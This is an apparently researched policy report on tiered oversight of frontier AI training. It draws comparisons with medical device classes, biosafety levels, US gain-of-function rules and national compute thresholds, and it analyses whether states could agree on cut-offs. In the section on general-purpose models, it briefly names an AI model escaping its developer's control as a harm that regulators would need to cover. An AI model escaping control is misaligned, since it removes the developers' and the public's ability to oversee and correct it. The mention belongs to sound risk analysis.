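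EU countries share one set of rules but still need help applying it consistently. The Commission's proposal would have the European Medicines Agency help national authorities coordinate their decisions on classification and borderline products, according to a European Parliament summary.

Regulators have found it easier to share evidence than to agree on classes. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run a joint programme in which all five can use one audit of a company's quality controls. Each country still decides what class a device is in and whether to approve it. The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)* includes plans for more work with the IMDRF and trials of common application templates. States could likewise accept the same test results and safety cases for AI, even if they set different cut-offs.

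### What a general-purpose model lacks

Device classes depend heavily on intended use. American law requires the FDA to judge a device's safety for the people it is meant for, under the conditions on its label. The eye program is for people with diabetes, so its maker can test it on a few hundred of them and count the mistakes. The FDA has authorised over 1,300 devices that use AI, and it can judge each of them this way.

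A frontier model has no comparable list of uses. The same model may write a student's essay and repair a bank's software. Its developer could label it for a narrow use, but the model would keep its other abilities. A chatbot that can recognise eye disease might not count as a medical device if its maker doesn't offer it for that purpose.

The most important harms in the top AI tiers also fall outside any intended use. No developer intends its model to help terrorists make a virus or to escape the company's control. Medical device regulators don't put a scalpel in a higher class because someone could commit murder with it, and they can ignore that possibility because one scalpel can't kill a million people. An AI regulator would have to consider everything a model could do if misused, which is why most tiered proposals classify models by capability or computation instead of intended use.

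Device law also deals mainly with the decision to sell a product. Its closest equivalent to approving a training run is the permission a maker needs before trying a risky experimental device on people. The maker presents results from laboratory and animal tests but doesn't have to prove yet that the device works. The FDA can limit the first trial to a few patients who consent. Approving a training run only up to a set stopping point would work much the same way, except that the people at risk couldn't all consent.

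## How do biosafety levels work, and do countries apply them alike?

Biosafety levels, the loose model for Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, rank laboratories by how well they contain dangerous microbes. As in most AI schemes, higher levels mainly require stronger safeguards, although they also require more evidence that the safeguards work. Most countries use four levels, but they don't always agree about which microbes belong at each level.

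### Two scales that are easy to confuse

A biosafety level describes a laboratory and the precautions its staff take, while a risk group describes a microbe and the disease it causes. A group 3 microbe does not always need a level 3 laboratory, though people often assume it does because both scales run from 1 to 4. The table condenses the American definitions in the *Risk Group Database* of ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals.

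| | Risk group (the microbe) | Biosafety level (the laboratory) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Causes no disease in healthy adults | For well-understood microbes that pose minimal hazard |
| 2 | Causes disease that is rarely serious and often preventable or treatable | For microbes that pose a moderate hazard to staff |
| 3 | Causes serious or lethal disease that may be treatable; high risk to the individual, low risk to the community | For microbes that can cause serious or lethal disease when somebody inhales them |
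| 4 | Causes serious or lethal disease, usually with no treatment; high risk to both | For exotic microbes that spread through the air and often kill, and for their relatives whose risk is unknown |

The right level also depends on the work. HIV is in risk group 3, but hospital laboratories routinely test blood for it at level 2, because the virus doesn't spread through the air and the test doesn't involve growing it. Growing large quantities of HIV would require stricter precautions.

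### What each level requires, and who checks

Each level adds to the precautions of the one below it.

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hand-washing, lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench |
| 2 | Restricted access, warning signs, and ventilated cabinets for any work that might throw droplets into the air |
| 3 | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows only inwards, and cabinets for all open work with the microbe |
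| 4 | A separate building or sealed zone, air-supplied suits or fully enclosed cabinets, a shower on the way out, and treatment of all waste |

In the United States, laboratories do much of the checking themselves. There is no overarching federal biosafety law with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, requires institutions it funds for genetic engineering research to run a biosafety committee. The Federal Select Agent Program sends inspectors, but it covers only listed microbes and toxins that could threaten the public. Federal rules mostly don't cover privately funded work with anything not on that list.

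The NIH rules apply to genetically modified microbes but not to natural ones. A laboratory that adds a harmless gene to the tuberculosis bacterium has to follow them, while one that grows the ordinary bacterium may not have to. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy that would cover all biohazards. The comment period closed in October 2026.

### Where the evidence gets stronger too

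The required evidence increases most clearly at level 3. Before a level 3 laboratory opens, engineers have to verify that it works as designed, for example by checking that air still flows the right way when a fan fails. Level 3 and 4 facilities then need retesting every year or after any significant modification, according to Michigan State University's summary of the American biosafety manual. A level 2 laboratory has to get its safety cabinets certified but doesn't have to test the whole facility.

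Laboratories at higher levels also have to report more. Under the current NIH rules, a level 2 laboratory must immediately report obvious exposures, while level 3 and 4 laboratories must also report possible ones. The draft policy would widen the difference by making level 3 and 4 laboratories report every incident, according to a table of changes from NIH (2026).

European law comes closer to requiring approval for individual projects. Under an EU directive on genetically modified microbes, a laboratory with suitable premises can begin a new project in the lowest risk class without telling anyone, as long as it keeps a record of its risk assessment. A project in either of the top two classes needs written consent from a national authority before it starts.

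Most of this evidence shows only that the safeguards work. A smoke test can show that air flows into a room, but not that the chance of an escape is below 1 in 10,000 a year, and the biosafety levels set no risk limit or required confidence. The tests also miss human factors, the most common problem. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* (2020) cites a review of recent laboratory infections that attributed most of them to human factors rather than faulty equipment. An AI regulator that tested a company's security every year would similarly miss the main problem if careless employees were the usual cause of security failures.

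### Why the WHO moved away from fixed levels

The WHO's earlier manuals described both risk groups and biosafety levels. By 2020 it had concluded that this encouraged people to choose a laboratory's biosafety level directly from the microbe's risk group. In its new manual, the WHO asks laboratories to assess each piece of work, considering how likely an accident is and how bad the consequences would be.

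All laboratories follow a set of core requirements. If the risk assessment shows that the remaining risk is unacceptable, the laboratory adds "heightened control measures". A few very dangerous kinds of work need "maximum containment". ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* matches heightened control to the old levels 2 and 3, and maximum containment to level 4.

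Suppose one team looks for tuberculosis DNA in samples in which the bacteria are dead, and another sprays live bacteria into a chamber to infect animals. A rule based only on the microbe would put both teams in the same kind of laboratory. That would waste money on the first team, a serious problem in countries that can't afford to run many high-containment laboratories. The WHO also wanted laboratories to pay more attention to training, since expensive ventilation can't make up for poorly trained staff.

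Fixed levels have the advantage of being easier to check. An inspector can see whether a laboratory has two sets of doors, but needs expertise to decide whether its risk assessment was sensible. The NIH acknowledges in its guidelines that risk assessment is subjective. A laboratory also has an incentive to find that its work is fairly safe, because stricter controls cost money and slow the work down.

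The WHO seems right about routine work, where a mistake usually harms a few people at most and a needless level 3 laboratory could use up a small country's budget. For the most dangerous work, its manual still sets out highly detailed and strict measures. The United States compromised differently, keeping all four levels but telling laboratories to assess the risk before choosing one.

### The same microbe in different groups

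*Comparison and Analysis of Biological Agent Category Lists* (Tian and Zheng, 2014) compares the American, EU and Chinese lists and finds that they agree about most microbes. China numbers its groups in the opposite direction, with 1 the most dangerous and 4 the least, so the table reverses the Chinese numbers to make 4 the most dangerous in every list.

| Microbe | United States | European Union | China |
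|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola virus | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Anthrax bacterium | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Rabies virus | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Yellow fever virus | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Eastern equine encephalitis virus | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Kyasanur Forest disease virus | 4 | 3 | 4 |

These entries come from lists published before 2014, and China's National Health Commission (2023) has since issued a new one.

The United States puts the anthrax bacterium and the rabies virus in risk group 2, while Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, Switzerland and Britain put both in group 3, according to ABSA International's database. The American description of group 2 diseases as "rarely serious" doesn't fit either very well, since rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms. But both diseases have vaccines, and neither normally spreads from person to person.

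The American government takes anthrax seriously, but mostly under rules separate from its risk groups. The bacterium is on the Select Agent list, and Tian and Zheng found it in the top American category for bioterrorism. Its low risk group mainly reflects the danger of an accident, and a scientist who handles it carefully is unlikely to start an epidemic, even though a terrorist could kill many people with it. Comparing risk groups alone would therefore give a poor picture of how strictly each country controls anthrax.

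Western countries split the other way on Kyasanur Forest disease, a tick-borne fever found in India. According to ABSA International, the United States, Canada, Australia and Switzerland put the virus in group 4, but the EU, Germany and Belgium put it in group 3. The NHS's *Category Group 4 Viruses* (2018), a British hospital list, also puts it in group 4. This matters more than a disagreement over whether a virus belongs in group 2 or 3, because level 4 laboratories are very expensive and only a few dozen exist. A German team might study the virus in a level 3 laboratory, while an American team would probably have to wait for space at level 4.

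Some of these differences are reasonable. China's top group includes microbes that nobody has found in China, which may explain why China is strict about Eastern equine encephalitis, a disease of the Americas. An escape does more harm where doctors have never seen the disease and nobody is immune. But Kyasanur Forest disease doesn't occur naturally in the United States or Germany, so geography can't explain why those two countries disagree about it.

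The definitions differ too. The WHO's 2004 manual described group 3 microbes as not ordinarily spreading from person to person, while the EU's definition includes microbes that may spread to the community. So two scientists who agreed on all the facts could put the same virus in different groups. Countries also use their lists differently. China's list specifies the laboratory level for each microbe, but American scientists are supposed to treat the risk group as only one factor in choosing the level.

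### The dispute over coronaviruses

Choosing a level is harder when nobody has studied the microbe. The SARS virus infected about 8,000 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed nearly 800. The American and Chinese lists both put it in the second-highest group, and laboratories normally grow it at level 3. Even so, after the epidemic ended, researchers caught it at work in Singapore, Beijing and Taiwan, where the infected researcher had been working in a level 4 laboratory.

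Bats carry many related viruses, most of which have never been known to infect a person. Shi Zhengli, who led research on these viruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, told the journal *Science* in 2020 that her laboratory did its coronavirus work at levels 2 and 3. Ian Lipkin, an American virologist, said the following year that people shouldn't be studying bat viruses at level 2. Nobody has settled whether the COVID-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident, but Lipkin's objection applies either way, because it concerns which precautions made sense before anyone knew what the viruses could do.

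The argument for level 2 is that risk groups are based on known disease, and these viruses had no record of causing any. Most of them probably can't infect people, and handling every bat sample at level 3 would make it much slower to find the few that can. The argument for level 3 is that they are close relatives of a virus that had already killed hundreds of people, and some could enter human cells in the laboratory.

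Level 4 covers little-known relatives of the microbes assigned to it, but level 3 has no equivalent rule for relatives of the SARS virus, so each laboratory had to decide how much the resemblance mattered.

Scientists have to choose a biosafety level before they run their experiments, but the evidence that would settle the choice comes largely from those experiments. For example, they find out whether a bat virus can infect human cells by exposing human cells to it. Even a small chance of disaster can justify choosing the stricter level, as it can for a training run that might belong in a higher tier.

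A similar dispute broke out in 2022, when researchers at Boston University combined the spike protein of the omicron variant with the original COVID-19 virus. In the type of mouse they used, omicron killed none, the combined virus killed 80% and the original killed all of them. Critics said the team had made a virus deadlier than omicron, while the university replied that the new virus was less deadly than the original. The team had worked at level 3 with the approval of the university's biosafety committee, but the two sides disagreed about whether the experiment also needed federal review.

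### Approving an experiment by its expected result

Research that gives a microbe dangerous new abilities is probably the closest parallel to a frontier training run, because officials have to judge a project by what it is likely to create. In a well-known example published in 2012, scientists altered H5N1 bird flu until it spread through the air between ferrets.

American rules for this research have changed repeatedly. In May 2025 an executive order required agencies to suspend funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research until they had a new policy. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) followed in July 2026, replacing a 2024 policy and earlier rules from 2012, 2014 and 2017. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the new policy as the first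 explicit prohibition.

The policy lists seven outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, or recreating an extinct one. It treats a project according to how likely the project is to produce one of these outcomes, if the result could also seriously harm society.

| Chance of a listed outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| The project aims for it, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it | No federal funding |
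| Experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood" | A review body must find that the project falls outside the ban |
| Technically possible but highly unlikely | The researcher confirms this in writing, and the review body may audit the statement |

Researchers must submit more paperwork the closer a project comes to banned work. For a borderline project, the researcher has to supply an initial analysis of the risks and benefits, then a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks if an agency wants to fund it. The evidence required therefore rises with the expected danger, and the burden of proof is on the researcher.

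Biosafety levels allow more dangerous work under stronger safeguards, but this policy denies funding to banned projects whatever their safeguards. The plan for a borderline project must change the experiment so that it won't produce a listed outcome, and moving the same experiment to a level 4 laboratory isn't enough.

Approval isn't final, because forecasts can be wrong. If a project may have crossed into the banned category, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Otherwise, the researcher and the institution can lose their federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

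### How likely is "non-trivial"?

The policy doesn't define "substantial" or "non-trivial" numerically. One expert might call a 5% chance of a more contagious virus substantial, which would mean a ban, while another might call it non-trivial, which would mean a review. The listed outcomes are also very broad. For example, scientists often adapt a human virus to infect mice so they can test vaccines, and this adaptation changes the range of animals the virus can infect. Whether that counts as dangerous depends on what the reviewers think could happen next.

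The government's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, calls the policy "a single, clear standard", but many scientists disagree. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks it could turn out to be either too lax or too strict, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, fears it will discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that the policy's broad categories could leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

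The suspensions partly support these complaints. Huxiu reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some useful research has probably stopped for little gain in safety. Defenders of the policy could reply that the old lists of microbes had the opposite fault, because a new or unlisted microbe could escape review altogether. The policy, like the WHO, relies on judgment rather than a list, which makes decisions less predictable.

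The reviewers may also lack independence. Reason (2025) reported that biosafety advocates wanted oversight from outside the department that funds the research, which would require an act of Congress. The new policy provides for an "independent third-party" review body, but the funding agencies set it up, and it only makes recommendations to them. It can audit at most a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their work is not dangerous.

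The policy also bans funding for mirror organisms, which are microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life. Nobody has made one, but in theory they could threaten every living thing. Scientists disagree about whether a ban makes sense yet, and the evidence can't settle the question because there has been no accident and there is no safe way to test whether the fear is misplaced.

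No international body approves individual experiments of this kind. WHO (2021) describes its biosafety manual as a de facto global standard, and WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* adds advice on national oversight, but governments decide how much of either to adopt. The United States influences work abroad through its funding. It won't fund life sciences research in "countries of concern", and laboratories elsewhere must meet American standards to receive a grant. At home, a private laboratory that takes no federal money can still legally do many of the banned experiments, and stopping it would require a new law.

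## Would states agree on where the tiers fall?

States probably won't agree soon. Countries put a few microbes in different risk groups, but they all have lists to compare. For frontier AI, governments have mostly set a single threshold each, at different levels and by different measures, and left companies to define any tiers above it. Many governments promised in 2024 to work out shared thresholds, but they have yet to publish one.

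### The lines governments draw now

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met this threshold or will meet it, which may be before training ends. The developer must also test the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The threshold mainly determines who has to make the case, since a developer can argue that a model above it is safe enough to be exempt from these duties, and the Commission can impose them on a smaller model that it considers just as risky.

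A White House order of October 2023 set its main threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, with a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers of models above either threshold had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. The Trump administration revoked the order on its first day in office, according to Lewis Brisbois' *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*.

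California brought back the 10^26 figure in SB 53, a law it passed in 2025. A developer above that threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model, and normally has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. If its yearly revenue is over $500 million, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

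China has no comparable compute line. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, grades risks from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it, so a less capable system that helps to run a power grid could rank above a more capable one in a laboratory. The framework is only guidance, but a binding rule requires a security assessment before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people.

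| Place | Where the line falls | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| United States, 2023 to January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Reports to the federal government |
| United States, since June 2026 | A secret level of skill at cyber tasks | Voluntary early access for the government |
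| California | 10^26 FLOP | Public reports and incident reports, plus a published risk framework from large companies |
| China (guidance) | Grades based on setting, intelligence and scale of use | Stricter recommended precautions at higher grades |

A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would come under the EU's rules but not California's. A virus-design model trained mainly on DNA sequences with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would have been reportable under the 2023 order, but it would fall far below both compute thresholds now in force.

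Companies set the tiers themselves. None of the compute thresholds determines whether a training run may go ahead, and the evidence required doesn't rise in steps above them. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, asks developers to define their own risk tiers in terms of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use, which may have several tiers. Two companies can therefore obey the same law while putting equally dangerous models in different tiers.

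### The secret American threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It directs security agencies to build a classified set of tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

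The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that they met the deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Officials discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out. A large company that knows where the line falls can plan around it, which gives it an advantage over smaller rivals that have to guess.

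The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) had asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, might be unable to test the same model as the NSA, and the two governments would find it much harder to agree on what the model can do.

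There are decent reasons for some secrecy. A list of the cyber tasks that most worry the NSA would help attackers, and developers who knew the tests could train their models to fail them. But these are mainly reasons to hide the test questions. The government could still describe in general terms what a covered model can do, such as break into a well-defended company network without human help.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the same official sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. That would probably make American decisions more reliable, but it wouldn't show other countries where the threshold is. Without seeing it, they can't adopt it or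 check whether it is just above what American companies plan to build next.

### From Seoul to Paris

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The thresholds would mark when a model's capabilities pose "severe risks" without suitable safeguards, for instance by helping someone build a chemical or biological weapon. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* adds that they also planned safety tests that would be compatible across borders. The signatories included the United States, Britain, France, Japan and India, but not China.

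The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced a general declaration without any thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign even that. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff at leading AI companies, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, as MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reports. A red line should be easier to negotiate than a set of tiers, because it marks only what nobody may do. But as of December 2026, governments haven't agreed on one.

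A year later, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) appeared on 21 September with signatures from leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. When the Dutch government published it the next day, the number of countries had risen to 21. The call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and governments to coordinate common standards. It also asks members of the United Nations to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

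*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the thresholds in the Dutch call as "agreed-upon". The call doesn't say that states must agree on them, or who would choose them, so it leaves open the hardest part of the problem. It also attaches only a mild consequence to crossing them. A government might accept a fairly low threshold if crossing it only led to a meeting, but oppose the same threshold if crossing it led to a long delay.

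Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the call when the Dutch government published it. Five of those six had signed in Seoul. The absence of the United States and China matters most because their companies train most of the world's leading models, so the countries that signed were largely asking for limits on models built elsewhere.

France, Japan and Britain did sign the next text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on 9 November. Nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, joined the nine countries behind it. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards, and agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format.

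The declaration doesn't name any thresholds, and developers would still follow the safety standards that each national authority sets or recognises. It may still be more useful than another promise to find thresholds. States can't agree that a tier begins at 100 points on a test if each uses a different test. Once they have comparable results for the same models, they will at least know whether they disagree about the facts or about how much danger to accept.

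### Talks between the United States and China

US and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Under President Trump the talks have become broader, but they remain vague. In September 2026 the US government announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but didn't explain what these would be, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

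Neither government has announced a shared capability or compute threshold. A joint system for approving training runs would need one. An incident channel can work without it, since a government can warn another about a runaway model before the two agree on which models are dangerous.

### What 166 experts wanted

Researchers at GovAI, the OECD's AI policy group and Oxford University ran the largest survey on the subject a few months after the Seoul summit (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). They invited 379 experts, 268 from the OECD's network and 111 AI researchers from outside it, and 166 took part. The experts rated up to 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

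On average, the experts mildly disagreed that there should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks (−0.67) or a single compute threshold (−0.53). Both averages fall between neutral and "somewhat disagree". They generally wanted different types of threshold for different purposes, such as one to decide which models need closer study and another to decide when a company should add safeguards.

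The surveyed experts were much less sure how many tiers each type of threshold should have. About 24% neither agreed nor disagreed that there should be at least two tiers of compute thresholds, and another 14% didn't know. On whether there should be more than two tiers of risk thresholds, the figures were about 25% and 9%. The survey does not show expert support for exactly four tiers.

The experts were clearer about who should set the thresholds. The statement that companies alone should set them had the lowest average score of all 98 (−1.43), yet current laws let companies define their own tiers. The experts also disagreed, more mildly, with leaving the decision to governments alone (−0.42). The statement with the most support was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), but the public can't verify the American threshold because it is secret.

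People in the private sector answered some questions quite differently from everyone else.

| Statement | Private sector | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Use compute thresholds to identify systems that need further scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Have separate thresholds for open models, which anyone can download | −0.42 | 0.52 |
| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 |
| Notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |

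In each case the private sector was less keen on a measure that could bring more oversight or restrict more models. That fits companies' interests, although people who build models may also know more about the weaknesses of compute as a metric. The comparison probably rests on very few people. The published averages are consistent with groups of 12 and 33, so a few different answers could have changed them noticeably.

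The survey is weak evidence about what states would accept. The experts answered anonymously and on their own behalf, and only about a quarter worked in the public sector. Two-thirds of those who gave a country lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada, and the results include no separate figure for China. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that asking so many questions about thresholds may have implied that thresholds were desirable.

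More importantly, the survey covered the types and number of thresholds, but not where they should fall. Two experts could both want three tiers but disagree by a factor of 100 about the compute at which the top one begins. A negotiator's answer would also put their own country's position in AI at risk, which the respondents' answers did not.

### Who gains from a given cut-off

Even states that agree completely about the danger have a reason to disagree about cut-offs, because the same cut-off can slow one country but not another. In a hypothetical example, North's best model scores 90 on a test of dangerous capability and South's scores 70. Each country would normally improve by 10 points a year. Suppose nobody can meet the standard of proof above the cut-off, so no country can train a model that scores higher, but models trained before the agreement can stay in use.

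| Cut-off | North and South after one year | North and South after three years | North's lead after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 and 80 | 120 and 100 | 20 |
| 75 | 90 and 70 | 90 and 70 | 20 |
| 95 | 90 and 80 | 90 and 90 | 0 |
| 105 | 100 and 80 | 100 and 100 | 0 |

A cut-off at 95 is just above North's best model. It blocks North's next model immediately, while South can keep improving for two years until it catches up. South should like this cut-off, and North will probably see it as a plan to take away its lead. A cut-off at 75 favors North, because it blocks both countries' next models but lets North keep a model that South is no longer allowed to match.

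At the low cut-off, North would have no reason to sign without the exemption for existing models, because it would have to withdraw its 90-point model. But the exemption would require South to accept permanent inferiority, and South could reasonably complain that its next model would face a standard that North's best model had never met. American medical device law made a similar exception for products already on sale in 1976, but those companies were competing for sales of devices such as pacemakers, while states may think their security is at stake.

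A standard that developers could eventually meet would reduce these effects but not remove them. If the evidence for a run above 95 took an extra year to produce, North's lead would shrink by about 10 points instead of disappearing. North might also recover some of the loss, because the first developers to produce such evidence would learn how and could help write the rules for everyone else.

The American government has already shown that it wants to protect its lead in AI. Before signing Order 14409, Trump pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could make the United States less competitive in AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) reports that on the day of the cancelled signing, he said he didn't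 want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead". A government that worried about its own order would presumably worry much more about a cut-off that stopped its companies' next training runs and let their rivals continue.

The choice of measure can favour one side too. Suppose South has fewer chips than North, but its engineers get three times as much capability from each FLOP. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, South could build a model that North would need 3 × 10^26 FLOP to match. North would therefore prefer a limit on capability, and South a limit on compute. Treaty proposals have put their thresholds anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and if two governments disagreed over those figures, the underlying reason might be that one had better engineers.

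Countries without frontier developers share the risk of a disaster but would have no training runs of their own to stop, so they have less to lose from a low cut-off. They still want to use the best models, and the September call asks for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". Such a country might therefore oppose a very low cut-off if it hoped to use foreign models in its hospitals.

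States could make the argument less about their rankings by basing each cut-off on a specific harm. They might start the top tier at the point where a model could help a small group with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. Both North and South could accept that reason, since neither would be safe from such a group. Some conflict would remain, because both would know roughly which country's models were closer to the line, and each could interpret doubtful test results in its own favour.

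States would most easily agree on a cut-off far above all their current plans. If North and South set theirs at 135, neither would have to change anything for four years. North would then reach the limit in the fifth year and South in the seventh. North alone would be held back for those two years, so it would have a strong reason to ask for a higher cut-off before they began.

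## Would states agree on how steeply the standard should rise?

States could agree on where every tier begins and still disagree about how much stricter the standard should become from one tier to the next. This may be harder to settle than the starting points, because a modest disagreement in the lowest tier can become a very large one by the highest.

### Two states with the same tiers

Suppose two states, Arden and Belmar, have signed a treaty with three capability tiers and agree about which models belong in each. In the lowest tier, Arden will approve a training run if the chance that the model is unsafe is at most 10%, while Belmar will accept at most 1%.

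Under the H/(H + B) rule, Arden must think approving an unsafe model is nine times as bad as refusing a safe one, and Belmar must think it is 99 times as bad. In the middle tier, Arden expects benefits to grow as fast as harms, so its ratio stays at 9. Belmar expects harms to grow ten times as much as benefits, so its ratio rises to 990. The last row assumes both trends continue.

| Tier | Chance of error Arden accepts | Chance of error Belmar accepts | Gap |
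|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 1% | Tenfold |
| Middle | 10% | About 0.1% | About a hundredfold |
| High | 10% | About 0.01% | About a thousandfold |

If Arden also expected harms to grow ten times as much as benefits, it would accept about 1% in the middle tier, and the gap would stay roughly tenfold. The states would then disagree about where the standard should start but agree on how steeply it should rise.

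In the middle tier, Arden wanted 10% and Belmar wanted 0.1%, and the midpoint depends on how the two figures are averaged. The ordinary average is about 5%, which is half of Arden's figure but 50 times Belmar's. The geometric average, 1%, would move each state by a factor of ten. Belmar's negotiators would need to settle the method of averaging before they agreed to meet halfway.

### The same dispute over chemical plants

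Regulators of dangerous industries have run into this problem with real limits. A common way to write such a limit is

F ≤ C/N^α,

where F is the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least N people. As TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, explains, C sets the starting level and α sets the steepness. If α is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times less likely. If α is 2, it must be 100 times less likely.

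In 2015 DNV GL, a company that certifies ships, compared such limits for the EU's maritime safety agency. The Netherlands and Hong Kong both set C at 1 in 1,000 in their rules for industrial plants, but the Netherlands set α at 2 and Hong Kong at 1.

| Deaths in one accident | Netherlands, greatest yearly chance | Hong Kong, greatest yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
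| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |

These figures are limits on the risk itself, not on doubt about a safety claim, but the gap grows just as it does between Arden and Belmar.

European countries have had a similar experience. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* compared countries carrying out the same EU directive on industrial accidents. Those that set numerical limits agreed that a hazardous plant should expose an ordinary resident to no more than a 1 in a million chance of death each year. For accidents with many deaths, only the Netherlands and Flanders had an F-N limit. Germany didn't estimate frequencies at all.

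The Danish agency saw good reasons to set α above 1. A large accident can overwhelm the emergency services, so more victims die, and it can devastate a small community. But the agency found no specific argument for 2. DNV GL doubted even the general case for a steep slope, because surveys had found that the public didn't want extra weight on rare accidents with many deaths once researchers removed other factors, such as blame and lack of control. If regulators with long records of industrial accidents can't settle how steep the slope should be, AI regulators are unlikely to settle it from their own data.

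### Who gains from a steep gradient

A government's view of the gradient will also depend on how it affects the country's position. North and South, the imaginary rivals from the dispute over cut-offs, illustrate this. Apart from the required evidence, North is ready to train a top-tier model today, and South will be ready in 12 months. Each country can start producing the evidence only once it is otherwise ready to train, and the work takes two months under a shallow gradient and 24 months under a steep one.

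| Rule | North starts training | South starts training | North's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow gradient | Month 2 | Month 14 | 12 months |
| Steep gradient | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months |
| Steep gradient, and South can reuse North's evidence | Month 24 | Month 24 | None |
| Steep gradient, but North already has approval | Month 0 | Month 36 | 36 months |

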